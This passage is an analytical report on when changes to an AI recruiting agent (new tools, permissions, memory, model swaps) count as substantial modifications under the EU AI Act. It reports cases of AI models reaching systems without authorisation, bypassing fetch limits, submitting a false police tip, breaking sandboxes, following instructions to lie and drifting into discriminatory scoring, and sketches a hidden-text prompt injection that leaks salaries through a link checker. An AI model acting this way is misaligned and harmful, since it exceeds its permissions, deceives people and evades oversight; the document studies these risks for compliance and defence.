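| Undoing the change | The company switches the tool off centrally within an hour, restores the previous configuration and uses the logs to find and inform affected candidates |
| Records | New version number, updated instructions for use, signed test reports |

The limits matter more than the manipulation test. An agent that passes all *n* independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. For 300 tests that is 1%, and attackers will try things that the testers did not. The entry therefore relies on software that holds back every message, and uses the test to check that this software works.

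An email cannot be recalled once it has reached a candidate, so undoing the change partly means repairing its effects. Nannini and colleagues consider checking afterwards insufficient for irreversible actions, such as external emails, if the remaining risk would be unacceptable. This is another reason for the recruiter to approve messages before they go out.

### How broad a plan may be

If the entry allowed only version 4.2 of one supplier's email service, it would stop applying as soon as the supplier released version 4.3, and the company would have to judge that update and each later one from scratch. If the entry allowed "any tool", the company would never have to judge a new tool, but it could hardly claim to have foreseen a change it had not assessed.

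The email entry avoids both problems by specifying what the tool may do. Any supplier's service qualifies if it stays within the limits and passes the tests, like the phones in the FDA's skin-lesion example. A company can check its plan by giving it to an outsider along with a description of a new tool. If that person can't tell whether the plan covers the tool, the entry is too vague.

The number of tools also limits how broad a plan can be. Five optional tools can form 32 sets, which a company could test one by one, but twenty can form over a million. Even within one set, as Nannini and colleagues note, an agent with *k* tools can take up to *kⁿ* paths in *n* steps. In ten steps, an agent with two tools can take up to 1,024 paths, and one with ten tools up to 10 billion. They conclude that testing every path is infeasible for all but trivial agents.

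A provider does not need to test every path if it can rule out the harmful ones. If the agent cannot send any message without approval, the order in which it calls its other tools makes little difference to the risk from messages. This approach works less well for the quality of scores, which may depend on anything the agent read along the way. A plan can therefore allow a fairly wide range of tools whose effects the software can limit, but should allow only a narrow range of tools that feed new information into the scoring.

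### Adaptation, learning and drift

A change plan mainly covers changes that people make, but an agent's behaviour can also change while it is running. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways this happens.

*Anticipated adaptation* stays within what the provider assessed. The agent chooses among documented tools, uses information from earlier in the session, or looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. The recruiting agent does this whenever it reads a new job profile. Such adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and risk-assessed it.

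*Learning after release* changes the model itself, for example when the company trains it further every night on recruiters' decisions. This may be a substantial modification unless the conformity assessment covered it.

*Emergent drift* is the hardest to deal with. An agent may combine tools in ways nobody expected, build up a memory that gradually changes its behaviour, move beyond its documented uses, or find ways around human oversight. Suppose the company let the recruiting agent keep notes from one vacancy to the next. A recruiter turns down three candidates with career breaks, and the agent notes that this employer prefers unbroken employment. It then starts giving lower scores to everyone with a gap, many of them mothers, even though nobody has changed the model, the tools or the instructions.

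The same mechanism can be classified differently depending on what the provider did beforehand. If the company had limited what the agent may note and tested the effect on scores, the agent's use of memory would count as anticipated adaptation. But documenting an unfair pattern does not make it acceptable, because the agent must meet the requirements either way.

### Can a drifting agent meet the requirements?

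Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently comply. In their view, a provider that cannot show that its agent stays within the assessed limits, or detect when it leaves them, fails the requirements for logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and the duty to monitor the agent after sale. They add that current agent frameworks do not produce adequate audit trails, and that researchers have not published validated methods for evaluating drift in multi-agent systems.

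The word "currently" is inaccurate. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues described the requirements as "already binding", but after the Digital Omnibus they apply to the recruiting agent only from December 2027, which gives providers a year to make drift traceable.

The conclusion also applies only to agents that nobody can trace. Such agents fail a traceability requirement almost by definition, so the disagreement is about which agents are untraceable. Nannini and colleagues propose avoiding this failure with saved states, continuous comparison with the baseline, automatic alerts when behaviour moves too far from it, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is a substantial modification.

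The best reply to them is that a provider can detect and limit drift without being able to explain it. The software company may never find out exactly why its agent began to mark down applicants for career breaks, but it can detect the change by having the agent score the same reference applications every week, stop the drift by deleting the memory, and use permissions to limit the damage in the meantime. The Act's logging rule, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which need not include explaining what caused every score. Nannini and colleagues partly accept this. In their view, a provider doesn't have to solve these engineering problems before release, but must address them as far as the requirements demand.

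It is less clear whether drift within assessed limits counts as "foreseen". Nannini and colleagues note that a provider can set limits on drift but cannot fully predict its course, and that the Commission has not said whether setting limits is enough. The exemption for learning systems supports treating such drift as foreseen, because it accepts changes within a range fixed beforehand.

The reply is weaker for recruitment than for many other uses. Permissions can stop an agent from sending emails, but the worst harm may come from the scores, which the agent must be free to set. Reference applications reveal only the kinds of unfairness that somebody thought to include. If forty employers' agents each have their own memory, the company has to run the tests forty times. The reply works for an agent with short-lived memory, few tools and regular checks of its scores by group, but not for one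 with lasting memory and wide access whose provider checks only the average score.

### An agent that changes itself behind a gate

Some developers want agents to rewrite their own instructions and tools. Akhtyamov simulated this for credit decisions and required every change to pass a test, the "admission gate", before it took effect. The agent could change its instruction text, how it called tools and how it combined its building blocks, while the model stayed fixed.

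The simulated task was to screen alerts about companies' owners. For example, when an alert concerned an owner on an official list, the correct response was to flag the case if that person held at least 25% of the company. Partway through each run, the rule changed. Depending on the run, the threshold rose, certain alerts no longer counted, or the calculation had to follow ownership through several layers of companies. The old configuration then flagged too many cases, and a search program proposed repairs.

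The gate tested each proposal on past cases, relabelled under the new rule. It admitted a change only if both of these conditions held:

- The change clearly reduced the type of error it was meant to fix. The reduction is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of errors corrected, *c* the number of new errors of the same type, and *n* the number of cases where that error is possible. The lower end of its 95% confidence interval had to be above zero.
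- No more than 0.5% of the cases that the agent previously got right became wrong.

One rejected proposal was to stop treating an official listing as a reason to flag anyone. Among 4,561 cases, this change removed 287 false alarms and added 4, an improvement of 6.2 percentage points. But it made 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers wrong, because the agent cleared people it should have flagged.

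For comparison, Akhtyamov replaced the gate with a simpler check, which admitted any change that reduced the errors visible in recent cases.

| Result over 90 runs | With the gate | With only the simpler check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes admitted | 144 | 550 |
| Admitted changes that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of true cases missed | 0 | 49 |

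The simpler check failed because analysts in the simulation reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so false alarms were obvious and most missed cases stayed hidden. The easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging. Recruitment has the same imbalance, since recruiters read the shortlisted applications and rarely the others. An agent that learned from their corrections would get feedback on weak candidates it had included, but hardly ever on good ones it had left out. A change plan for such an agent should require people to review a sample of the applications it left off the shortlist.

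The gate also blocked good changes. When it used labels from before the rule change, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that were exactly correct. Someone therefore has to write the new rule before the agent can adapt to it. Even with the right labels, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs with the most severe change to the ownership calculation. Doubling the tolerance to 1% fixed this without letting in any harmful changes.

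These results support testing on full histories, but they provide little evidence of how real agents would behave. Neither the agent nor the program proposing changes was a language model, all the data were synthetic, and the library of building blocks already contained the correct repair. Akhtyamov also calls the finding of zero harmful changes a weak test, because the separate past cases came from the same stream as those the gate used. The simulation had no data on protected groups, so it provides no evidence on discrimination.

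Akhtyamov argues that a provider could describe the permitted changes and the gate in its technical documentation, which would make the changes pre-determined under Article 43(4). That is plausible for the simulation, where the agent could choose only from a short list of edits. A language model that writes its own instructions has no such list, so the plan would come close to permitting "any change that passes the test" and would depend entirely on that test. A reliable test is even harder to build for recruitment, because no rule can correctly relabel past applications according to who would have done the job well.

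### General-purpose agents that were never assessed

A general-purpose agent that nobody has assessed as high-risk has no baseline. Article 12 does not require it to keep logs either, so there may be no record of how its use changed. Yet with access to tools, it can end up in a high-risk use without anyone having decided that it should.

Suppose a company buys a general office assistant and uses it to summarise documents. The IT department connects it to the personnel database so that employees can check their remaining holiday, and later to the project planner so that teams can see deadlines. A manager then asks the assistant to staff a new project by Friday. The database connection also gives access to performance reviews, so the assistant reads them, compares employees and proposes who should do what. Annex III lists allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits as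 a high-risk use, but neither the vendor, the IT department nor the manager had planned for the assistant to be used this way.

CERRE gives the example of a university where teaching staff use a general-purpose system to draft exam exercises and sample solutions, then grade the students' answers by hand. CERRE finds it unclear whether this support is close enough to the high-risk uses in education. If the university then connected the platform where students submit work, staff could ask the system to compare each answer with the sample solution. That would be much closer to evaluating students, even if the university had connected the platform only to send deadline reminders.

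Responsibility is hard to assign in the staffing example because nobody clearly changed the intended purpose. An authority that followed the Commission's draft guidelines would start with the vendor's documents. If these did not consistently exclude personnel decisions, the vendor would have sold an unassessed high-risk system, and the question of substantial modification would not arise. If the vendor did exclude them, the authority would look at the employer next, but would still have difficulty identifying when the employer changed the purpose.

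Nannini and colleagues advise vendors of general-purpose agents either to exclude high-risk uses, both in the contract and by technical means, or to design for the strictest rules that a foreseeable use would trigger. They consider a general disclaimer insufficient if the agent's tools make high-risk uses easy. But the vendor may not know what an employer's database contains, so the employer has to set some of the technical limits.

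An employer could keep its own simple baseline, listing every connected tool, the data it exposes and the uses the employer has ruled out. The employer would check this list before connecting any source of information about people. In the staffing example, the IT department would have noticed that employees needed only their holiday balance, and could have blocked access to the reviews.

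## Judging a new tool or a wider permission

A change plan clears the changes it covers, but customers will also ask for tools outside the plan. For each one, the provider has to decide whether adding it alters the agent's intended purpose or creates a real possibility that the agent no longer meets a requirement.

A wider permission deserves the same scrutiny as a new tool. A function that reads a database and one that writes to it may share almost all their code, but only the second can damage the records. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), a survey of legal definitions of agentic AI, argues that regulators focus too much on how advanced a model is. A very capable model that only produces text cannot act on anything, whereas an older, smaller one can if it runs in a loop with write access to a database.

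### Six questions to ask

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's basic compliance task is to list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Comparing that list before and after a change answers most of the questions below. The last two concern who controls the new action.

| Question | What to compare with the baseline | Requirement at stake |
|---|---|---|
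| What can the agent now do? | Every action the software permits, including ones nobody intends | Risk management (Article 9), and the intended purpose if the action serves a new use |
| Can someone undo it? | The time and effort this takes, and what happens in the meantime | Risk management, and human oversight (Article 14), which includes being able to stop the system |
| Whom does it reach? | New groups of people, or many more of them | Risk management, and data (Article 10), since test data must suit the people concerned |
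| What data does it expose? | Data that can leave, and new data that can influence scores | Cybersecurity (Article 15) for data that leaves, data and accuracy (Articles 10 and 15) for data that enters |
| Can outside content steer it? | Text from applicants, websites or suppliers that the model reads before acting | Cybersecurity and robustness (Article 15) |
| Does a person still approve it? | What the person sees, and whether the software really waits | Human oversight (Article 14) |

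The provider should answer for everything the software lets the agent do, even if the instructions tell it to do less. If an email tool accepts any address, the agent can email anyone, even if its instructions mention only candidates. A model may fail to follow an instruction, but it cannot call a function that the software withholds. Osmond and Jego nevertheless treat an agent's instructions and its tools as equally strict limits.

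Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, also suggests asking whether an agent acts only when prompted or can start something by itself much later. Nugteren proposes this question, together with the scope and sensitivity of an agent's tools, for deciding which agents should count as high-risk. It is just as useful for judging a change, because a recruiter who approved a plan on Monday has not necessarily approved the email that the agent sends on Friday.

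When an answer changes, the provider looks in the assessment file for evidence that covers the new situation. Sometimes it only needs to rerun an existing test, for instance to confirm that scores have not changed. If it must invent a new kind of test, the first assessment almost certainly did not cover the risk, and the change is probably substantial.

### What agents have done with the access they had

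The clearest evidence of what a tool adds would come from running the same agent on the same tasks with and without it. Neither Anthropic's vending machine trials nor its reports from autumn 2026 include such a controlled comparison, but the reports describe incidents that could not have happened without a particular kind of access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Without that connection, the models could not have reached those systems.

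Anthropic found three of the four incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. The fourth was in transcripts the search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, found nothing else as serious.

These were hacking tests on models without their usual safeguards, so the rate does not apply to a recruiting agent. But it does show how little a normal test can reveal about rare actions. If an agent took such an action once in every 47,000 runs, a provider that ran 300 tests would have less than a 1% chance of seeing it. The same agent would do it about 20 times a year if it handled a million applications.

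Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judges that the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

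Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in July a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model presumably had no tool made for contacting the police, but it had one for using web pages, including pages with forms. A provider that lists "browsing" as a single action would miss that it can include submitting forms.

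Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This kind of restriction works even when a model misunderstands its instructions. The decision does not show that live web access is unacceptable in a product, where customers may need it. A list of incidents also cannot show how often an agent with web access misuses it.

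### Six changes to the recruiting agent

Suppose that none of the following changes is in the company's change plan.

| Change | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it reach? | What data moves? | Can outsiders steer it? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading recruiters' calendars | Nothing to undo | Recruiters | Appointments in | Perhaps, through invitations | No action to approve |
| Searching applicants' social media | Not once it has influenced a decision | Applicants and people who share their names | Private lives in, names out | Yes, through posts | Nobody |
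| Running code in a closed environment | Yes, by deleting the environment | Nobody outside | None in or out | Yes, through CVs | Nobody |
| Writing to personnel records | Partly | Employees | Facts or judgements into lasting records | Yes, through CVs | Depends on the design |
| Sending rejections without approval | No | Applicants | Decisions out | Yes, through CVs | Nobody |
| Handling 200 applications between checks, up from 20 | Partly | The same applicants, more at a time | Nothing new | As before | The recruiter, but later |

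#### Reading recruiters' calendars

Letting a hiring agent see when a recruiter is free is probably not a substantial modification. The agent gains no power over anything outside itself, and the recruiter's availability has no bearing on who should get a job.

However, calendars also contain text. An entry might mention that a candidate is pregnant, and the model could read it before scoring her application. Since anyone can send an invitation, an applicant could plant instructions for the model in one. Neither problem arises if the tool returns only free and busy times. If it returns full entries, the provider should treat the change as substantial unless it can show that the entries don't influence scores.

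#### Searching applicants' social media

Adding a tool that reads applicants' social media posts is very likely a substantial modification, even though the tool only reads. Posts can reveal an applicant's religion, illness or political views. The original tests contained no such data, so they don't cover how the agent would handle it. The tool can also find the wrong person. If it picks the right profile for 95% of 10,000 applicants, the agent scores 500 people partly on somebody else's posts.

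The provider assessed an agent that compared applications with a job profile, and that system did not include looking applicants up. This is true even if, as an employer might argue, recruiters already do so by hand and the purpose is still to evaluate candidates.

The answer might change if search results could not affect the score. For example, the tool might open only a portfolio link the applicant supplied, and show the page to the recruiter after the agent has finished scoring.

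#### Running code in a closed environment

The agent might write short programs to convert unusual file formats or add up years of experience. Adding this ability is probably not a substantial modification if the code cannot reach the network, other files or the employer's systems. If the results feed into scores, the provider should rerun its scoring tests.

The counterargument is that a code runner can replace many other tools. An agent that can write programs and reach the network can build its own email sender, so one gap in the environment's restrictions may give it dozens of new actions at once. Nannini and colleagues note that the draft European cybersecurity standard for AI treats open-ended code execution as a risk. In Anthropic's four cases, the environment was supposed to have no internet access.

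The provider therefore needs evidence that the environment is closed. It can run a program inside it that tries to contact a server the provider controls, then check whether the server received anything. If it did, the agent has unlisted abilities, and the provider should either close the gap before release or treat the change as substantial.

#### Writing to personnel records

Giving the agent write access to personnel records is likely to be a substantial modification because the agent would then affect employees as well as applicants. A wrong note could influence a promotion or dismissal years later, and the AI Act lists decisions about both as high-risk uses. Restoring the database would remove the note but would not undo anything a manager had already done because of it.

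The company has a decent counterargument if the permission is narrow. An agent that only copies a new hire's name, address and start date into a new record is doing clerical work after a recruiter has made the decision.

The fields that the agent may write to would probably determine whether the change is a substantial modification. Creating a new record from a fixed list of copied fields should fall below the threshold, particularly if the recruiter confirms it. Editing existing records, or storing the agent's own scores and comments in them, should count as a substantial modification.

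A customer who connects a model to a live database fundamentally alters the system, as Osmond and Jego argue. They also argue that the Act provides no clear framework for liability, but Article 25 sets a rule for when such a customer becomes the provider.

#### Sending rejections without approval

This change is almost certainly substantial, because applicants would receive final decisions that no person has seen. If the agent rejects a candidate by mistake, an apology does not help once the candidate has accepted another job. Nannini and colleagues also list Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, among the rules that recruiting agents can trigger.

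If a recruiter with 300 drafts approves them without reading them, the agent already falls short on human oversight, and the provider should repair the approval step instead of removing it.

The change is close to routine if the software lets the agent write only to people whom a recruiter has individually marked as rejected, and if the messages use a fixed text, because the agent is then delivering a person's decision. If the agent were allowed to reject everyone who is "clearly unsuitable", it would be making the decision again.

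#### Handling more applications before a human check

Suppose in the assessed version the recruiter gets a shortlist after every 20 applications, and the company wants to change this to every 200. The best reason for calling the change routine is that the agent gains no tool or data source and scores each application as before.

At the new setting, a fault can do more harm before anyone notices it. Let *N* be the number of applications between checks, and *p* the probability that a check reveals the fault. If the fault begins just after a check, the agent processes an average of *N*/*p* applications before someone discovers it. With a 50% chance per check, that is 40 applications at the old setting and 400 at the new one. Recruiters may also check a longer list less carefully. If the chance falls to 20%, the average at the new setting rises to 1,000.

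Lengthening the list from 20 to 25 entries would hardly matter, but a tenfold increase is probably substantial because the original evidence on human oversight came from short lists. The provider can test whether oversight still works by planting errors in lists of both lengths. If recruiters catch the same share of errors in the long lists, and no applicant hears anything before the check, the case for a reassessment is much weaker.

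### Why tools must be judged together

The recruiting agent may end up with several of these tools, and the risk of each depends on what else the agent can do. Consider three tools that would each be fairly harmless in an agent of its own:

- A salary look-up returns applicants' pay expectations. The data are private, but they go only to the recruiter, who may see them anyway.
- A document reader opens the work samples that applicants upload. A sample may contain hidden instructions, but the agent has nothing worth stealing.
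- A link checker visits a web address and reports whether the page still exists. It contacts outside servers, but has nothing private to send.

Suppose one agent has all three. An applicant uploads a work sample containing white text on a white background. The hidden text tells the agent to look up the other finalists' salary expectations, then check a link to the applicant's website with those figures added to the end of the address. If the agent complies, the applicant's server records the full address, and the applicant can ask for slightly less than everyone else. The agent will have leaked the figures without sending an email or making a call outside its permissions.

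Adding a 21st tool to an agent creates 20 new pairs of tools, which a provider could check by hand. But in the salary example no pair is enough for the theft, so the provider would have to check groups of three. The new tool forms one such group with each pair of existing tools. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* tools, so the 21st tool adds 190 groups to check.

Labelling each tool is quicker. The provider notes whether the tool gives access to private data, brings in text from outsiders, or can send anything out. For 21 tools, that requires 63 yes-or-no answers. If all three properties occur among the tools the agent can use in the same run, the provider needs a barrier between them. The Spanish data protection authority's "rule of 2" works in much the same way. The recruiting agent already has the first two properties, and the harmless-looking link checker would add the third by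 letting it send data out.

The company could let the link checker open only addresses that appear unchanged in an application, but an attacker could list a hundred links and tell the agent to open number 52 if a rival wants €52,000. It would be safer for ordinary software to check every link before the model receives the file. A list of permitted websites also has a weakness, as Claude's use of link shorteners suggests, because a filter that checks only the requested address does not detect where the link leads.

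Labels help against data theft but miss other risky combinations of tools. For example, a social media search that finds the wrong person does no lasting harm if the recruiter notices the mistake. But if the agent can also write to personnel records, the mistake may stay there for years.

Testing parts separately can miss most of the risk, as a 2024 experiment with models instead of tools showed. In the experiment, which Nugteren cites, a combination of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. The experiment simulated deliberate misuse with models that are now old, so the figures don't predict how often combining tools will cause harm by accident.

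A provider also cannot count on identifying the cause of a failure afterwards. In a 2025 study of systems with several agents, also cited by Nugteren, the best AI methods identified the agent responsible for a failure 53.5% of the time and the step where it went wrong 14.2% of the time.

The Commission's draft guidelines on classification support judging an agent and its tools as a whole. Nugteren explains that they would treat components that jointly influence a high-risk decision as a single AI system, and that this includes agents. The guidelines concern which systems are high-risk, not which changes are substantial, but it would be odd to classify an agent as a whole and then judge its tools one by one.

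### Tools chosen while the agent is running

Some agents have no fixed list of tools. When a task arrives, their software searches a registry (an online catalogue of tools from many suppliers) and loads those that seem to fit. Shared technical formats such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol make these tools easy to connect.

Suppose the recruiting agent receives an application in Finnish, finds a translation tool in such a registry and sends it the CV. Nobody at the company chose the tool. For a substantial modification, Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, but it does not specify who must make it.

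If the company assessed a closed registry of 30 tools, the agent's choice of one of them is ordinary operation. But if any supplier can add tools, the company has in effect allowed the agent to use any tool added later. That change happened on the day the company connected the registry, and the six questions apply to the worst tool the registry would accept. By that standard, connecting a high-risk agent to an open registry is nearly always a substantial modification, because nobody can rule out a tool that keeps copies of every CV.

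A provider is responsible even for tools it has never seen, because it chose to let the agent use them. It can also set conditions that a tool must meet. The software could accept only translation services that have a contract with the company, store nothing and return only text. These conditions control where the data go, but they don't ensure good translations, and a service that translates Finnish poorly could lower the scores of every Finnish applicant. The company would still have to test each service on applications whose correct scores it knows.

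### Tools that a remote supplier alters

A tool can also change while its name stays the same. Suppose a recruiting company's agent uses an outside service to confirm that applicants hold the degrees they claim, and the service returns yes, no or unknown. The supplier then adds a "reliability score" based partly on the applicant's postcode. The agent reads the score and starts to rank people from poorer districts lower, even though the recruiting company has released nothing new.

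The new score changes the agent if nothing stops it from reaching the model. The change was unplanned and casts doubt on the evidence about accuracy and bias, so it is probably substantial. The assessment covered an agent whose inputs included a degree check but not a postcode score, which weakens any argument by the company that only the supplier's product changed.

Three precautions help. The company's software can compute a short fingerprint of the tool's description whenever the agent starts, and switch the tool off if the fingerprint differs from the one on file. This detects a rewritten description, but not a change in the tool's behaviour if the description stays the same. Regular test calls with known answers detect some changes in behaviour, but not a new field that the tests ignore. The strongest precaution is to let only the three expected answers through to the model. The software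 would then discard the reliability score before it reached the model, so the supplier's change would not change the agent. An answer restricted in this way also can't carry hidden instructions.

The written agreement that Article 25(4) requires should also oblige the supplier to notify the company of changes to the tool. If the tool is open-source, the company can instead run its own copy and choose when to update it.

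### Does every tool call need a reassessment?

Using a system is not the same as changing it, so the definition does not require a company to reassess its agent for every tool call. If forty employers each receive 1,000 applications a month and the agent makes ten tool calls per application, it makes 400,000 calls a month, each in slightly different circumstances, and no company could reassess its agent that often.

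The opposite objection is harder to dismiss. Osmond and Jego argue that an agent works out its steps as it goes, so its developer cannot foresee them. If the agent may also pick its own tools, an assessment made before release covers very little of what it will do. The provider could describe every unexpected action as normal operation, and an employer could learn almost nothing about the agent's actions from the CE marking.

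Both objections are much weaker if the provider assesses limits instead of individual steps, as in the change plan. Software then enforces these limits at every call, which takes milliseconds and is not a reassessment. The provider needs to consider a new assessment when it changes a limit. If it discovers that a limit never worked, it must correct that limit, even though nobody has modified the system.

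Adding a tool that supplies new facts about applicants may require a reassessment even if the tool cannot send, write or delete anything, because software cannot detect whether a true fact has made a score unfair.

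## Judging a change of the underlying model

Suppose the software company replaces the recruiting agent's language model with a newer version. The agent can still only fetch applications and job profiles, and the recruiter still decides. But every score now comes from a different model, which may also call the tools in a different order or stop earlier when one returns an error. Because the agent's permitted actions haven't changed, the provider has to compare its behaviour before and after the replacement.

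Providers will often face a change of underlying model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by 9 November. The price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (pieces of words), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Version 5.2 also generates text up to 30% faster than 5.1. Few companies would keep an older model at a higher price without a good reason.

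### Four ways a model can change

How far a provider can plan for a change of model in its initial assessment depends on who makes the change and how much warning the provider gets.

| What happens | Who sets the date | What the initial assessment can cover |
|---|---|---|
| The provider chooses another model | The provider | Other existing models, and perhaps later versions that pass fixed tests |
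| The supplier changes what runs under the same model name | The supplier, perhaps without the provider noticing | Very little, unless the provider can fix the version |
| The supplier withdraws the model | The supplier, or a government | A backup model that the provider has already tested |
| The provider changes a setting, such as reasoning effort | The provider | Every setting it expects to use |

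#### The provider chooses another model

If the company tested three existing models during its initial assessment and documented the results for each, it can later switch between them without a new assessment. Planning for a model that does not exist yet is harder. The company could use software to hold back every message from a new email tool, but no software can ensure that a new model reads CVs fairly, so a plan for future models has to rely almost entirely on tests.

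Whether such a plan makes the swap "foreseen" is open to argument. One argument that it does is that the exemption for learning systems also covers changes when the provider knows only their limits. But a system that keeps learning develops from the one the provider assessed, while a new model may have abilities that the planned tests don't measure. The plan is more convincing if it covers only the next versions from one supplier and specifies the test cases and pass marks. A plan that allowed "any equivalent model" would let the company decide later what "equivalent" means.

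CERRE mentions the exemption for learning systems as another possible route for a swap, but it fits no better than it does for new tools. (A company that trains the model further itself may also become the provider of a general-purpose model, which is a separate question.)

#### The supplier changes the model behind the same name

An agent's software requests a model by name. If the name refers to a product line rather than a fixed version, the supplier can switch the agent to a new model overnight. The provider probably expected some updates, but it did not assess this one, so the change does not count as foreseen under the definition. Not knowing about the update doesn't help the provider either, because the definition exempts only foreseen changes.

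Even when the version is fixed, the same model may not answer every request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic warned that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that with Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Early tests recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with version 5.1.

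Suppose this arrangement applied to the recruiting agent. An applicant for a security job writes that she tests companies' defences by breaking into their systems. Her CV might trigger the safeguard, in which case an older model would score her while the newer one scored her competitors. If the supplier then relaxes the safeguard, the older model will score a different set of applicants. The provider should therefore record the fallback models in its baseline, have the software log which model answered each request, and rerun any application that the wrong model scored.

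#### The supplier withdraws the model

Suppliers eventually stop running old models. A provider can foresee this without having assessed the replacement. Once the old model is retired, the provider cannot go back to it if the new one performs poorly.

A withdrawal can also come without warning. A US export-control directive led to the suspension of access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its release, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page from the software vendor Bike4Mind. Anthropic restored access on 1 July. A recruiting company that depended on the model would have had to stop its service for almost three weeks or switch to another model immediately.

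The AI Act's definition makes no exception for model changes that someone else forces on the provider. This seems right, because an applicant faces the same risk from an untested model whatever the reason for using it. The recruiting company could at least carry out a new assessment itself, while the maker of the hospital triage assistant would have to wait for its notified body. Both would be better off including a backup model in the initial assessment. Another option is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, because a provider that runs its own copy can decide when to replace it.

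A model's retirement could also end the exemption for agents that were on the market before December 2027. If the replacement model behaves differently enough to count as a significant change in design, the agent's provider takes on all the high-risk duties at a time it did not choose.

#### The provider changes a setting

Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. Changing this setting can change the results even though the model's parameters stay the same. More effort does not always improve them. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business, at high effort rather than maximum effort. Anthropic had originally reported that the best result came at maximum effort, and corrected this two days later.

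Changes to settings are the easiest of these to foresee because there are usually only a few settings. If the recruiting company might want to lower the effort level to save money, it can test the agent at each level during the initial assessment. It should also specify the level in every request, because the supplier can change the default without notice.

### How much behaviour can shift between versions

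In a safety test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a closed environment for running a model) and recorded how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The two Mythos versions are only five months apart. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, with fewer safeguards.

The newer version behaved better in this case. The figures come from a test designed to elicit misbehavior, so they don't predict how often a recruiting agent would do something similar, but they do show that the effect of a weak permission depends on the model. Suppose the recruiting agent's software has always left the password for the personnel database in a file that the agent can read. If the old model never used the password, years of clean logs would not show whether the next model will.

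A newer version of a model can be worse in some respects. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often followed standing instructions to lie. During outside testing, it also exploited a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment, though Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. If an employer instructs its agent to tell candidates that a filled vacancy is still open, one version might refuse and its successor might comply, even though the instructions and tools are the same.

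#### Why a general score is not enough

A provider that relies on published benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) instead of testing its own agent may miss differences in how well models do real work. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own daily work and graded the results by hand against the standard it sets for its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that none of the six models met the standard.

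A month earlier, the previous versions had both averaged 65% on Epoch's work tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). If the two rounds are comparable, upgrading Claude to the next version brought a large gain on these tasks, while upgrading from GPT-6 Astra to its successor brought none. This difference is only suggestive, because the tasks or the grading may have changed between rounds, but a company could not have learned of it from the index.

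Rankings also depend on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. A company that chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for writing code.

A better general benchmark is unlikely to solve the problem for recruitment either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes 206 tasks built with specialist partners to represent valuable professional work. The tasks cover eleven fields, from chip design to law, but not recruitment. Even a recruitment benchmark would test the model with somebody else's instructions, tools and job profiles. A published score can help a provider decide which models to try, but only tests of the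 recruiting agent can provide evidence that it still complies.

### How to test whether two models are equivalent

The company first has to decide how large a drop in performance it would accept. Suppose it chooses 2 percentage points, then runs the whole agent, once with each model, on 500 past applications for which experienced recruiters have agreed who belonged on the shortlist. The agent gets 460 right (92%) with the old model and 445 right (89%) with the new one.

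The measured drop is 3 points, but another 500 applications would have given a slightly different figure. If the company treats the two results as independent samples of *n* cases each, with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% interval for the true drop is approximately:
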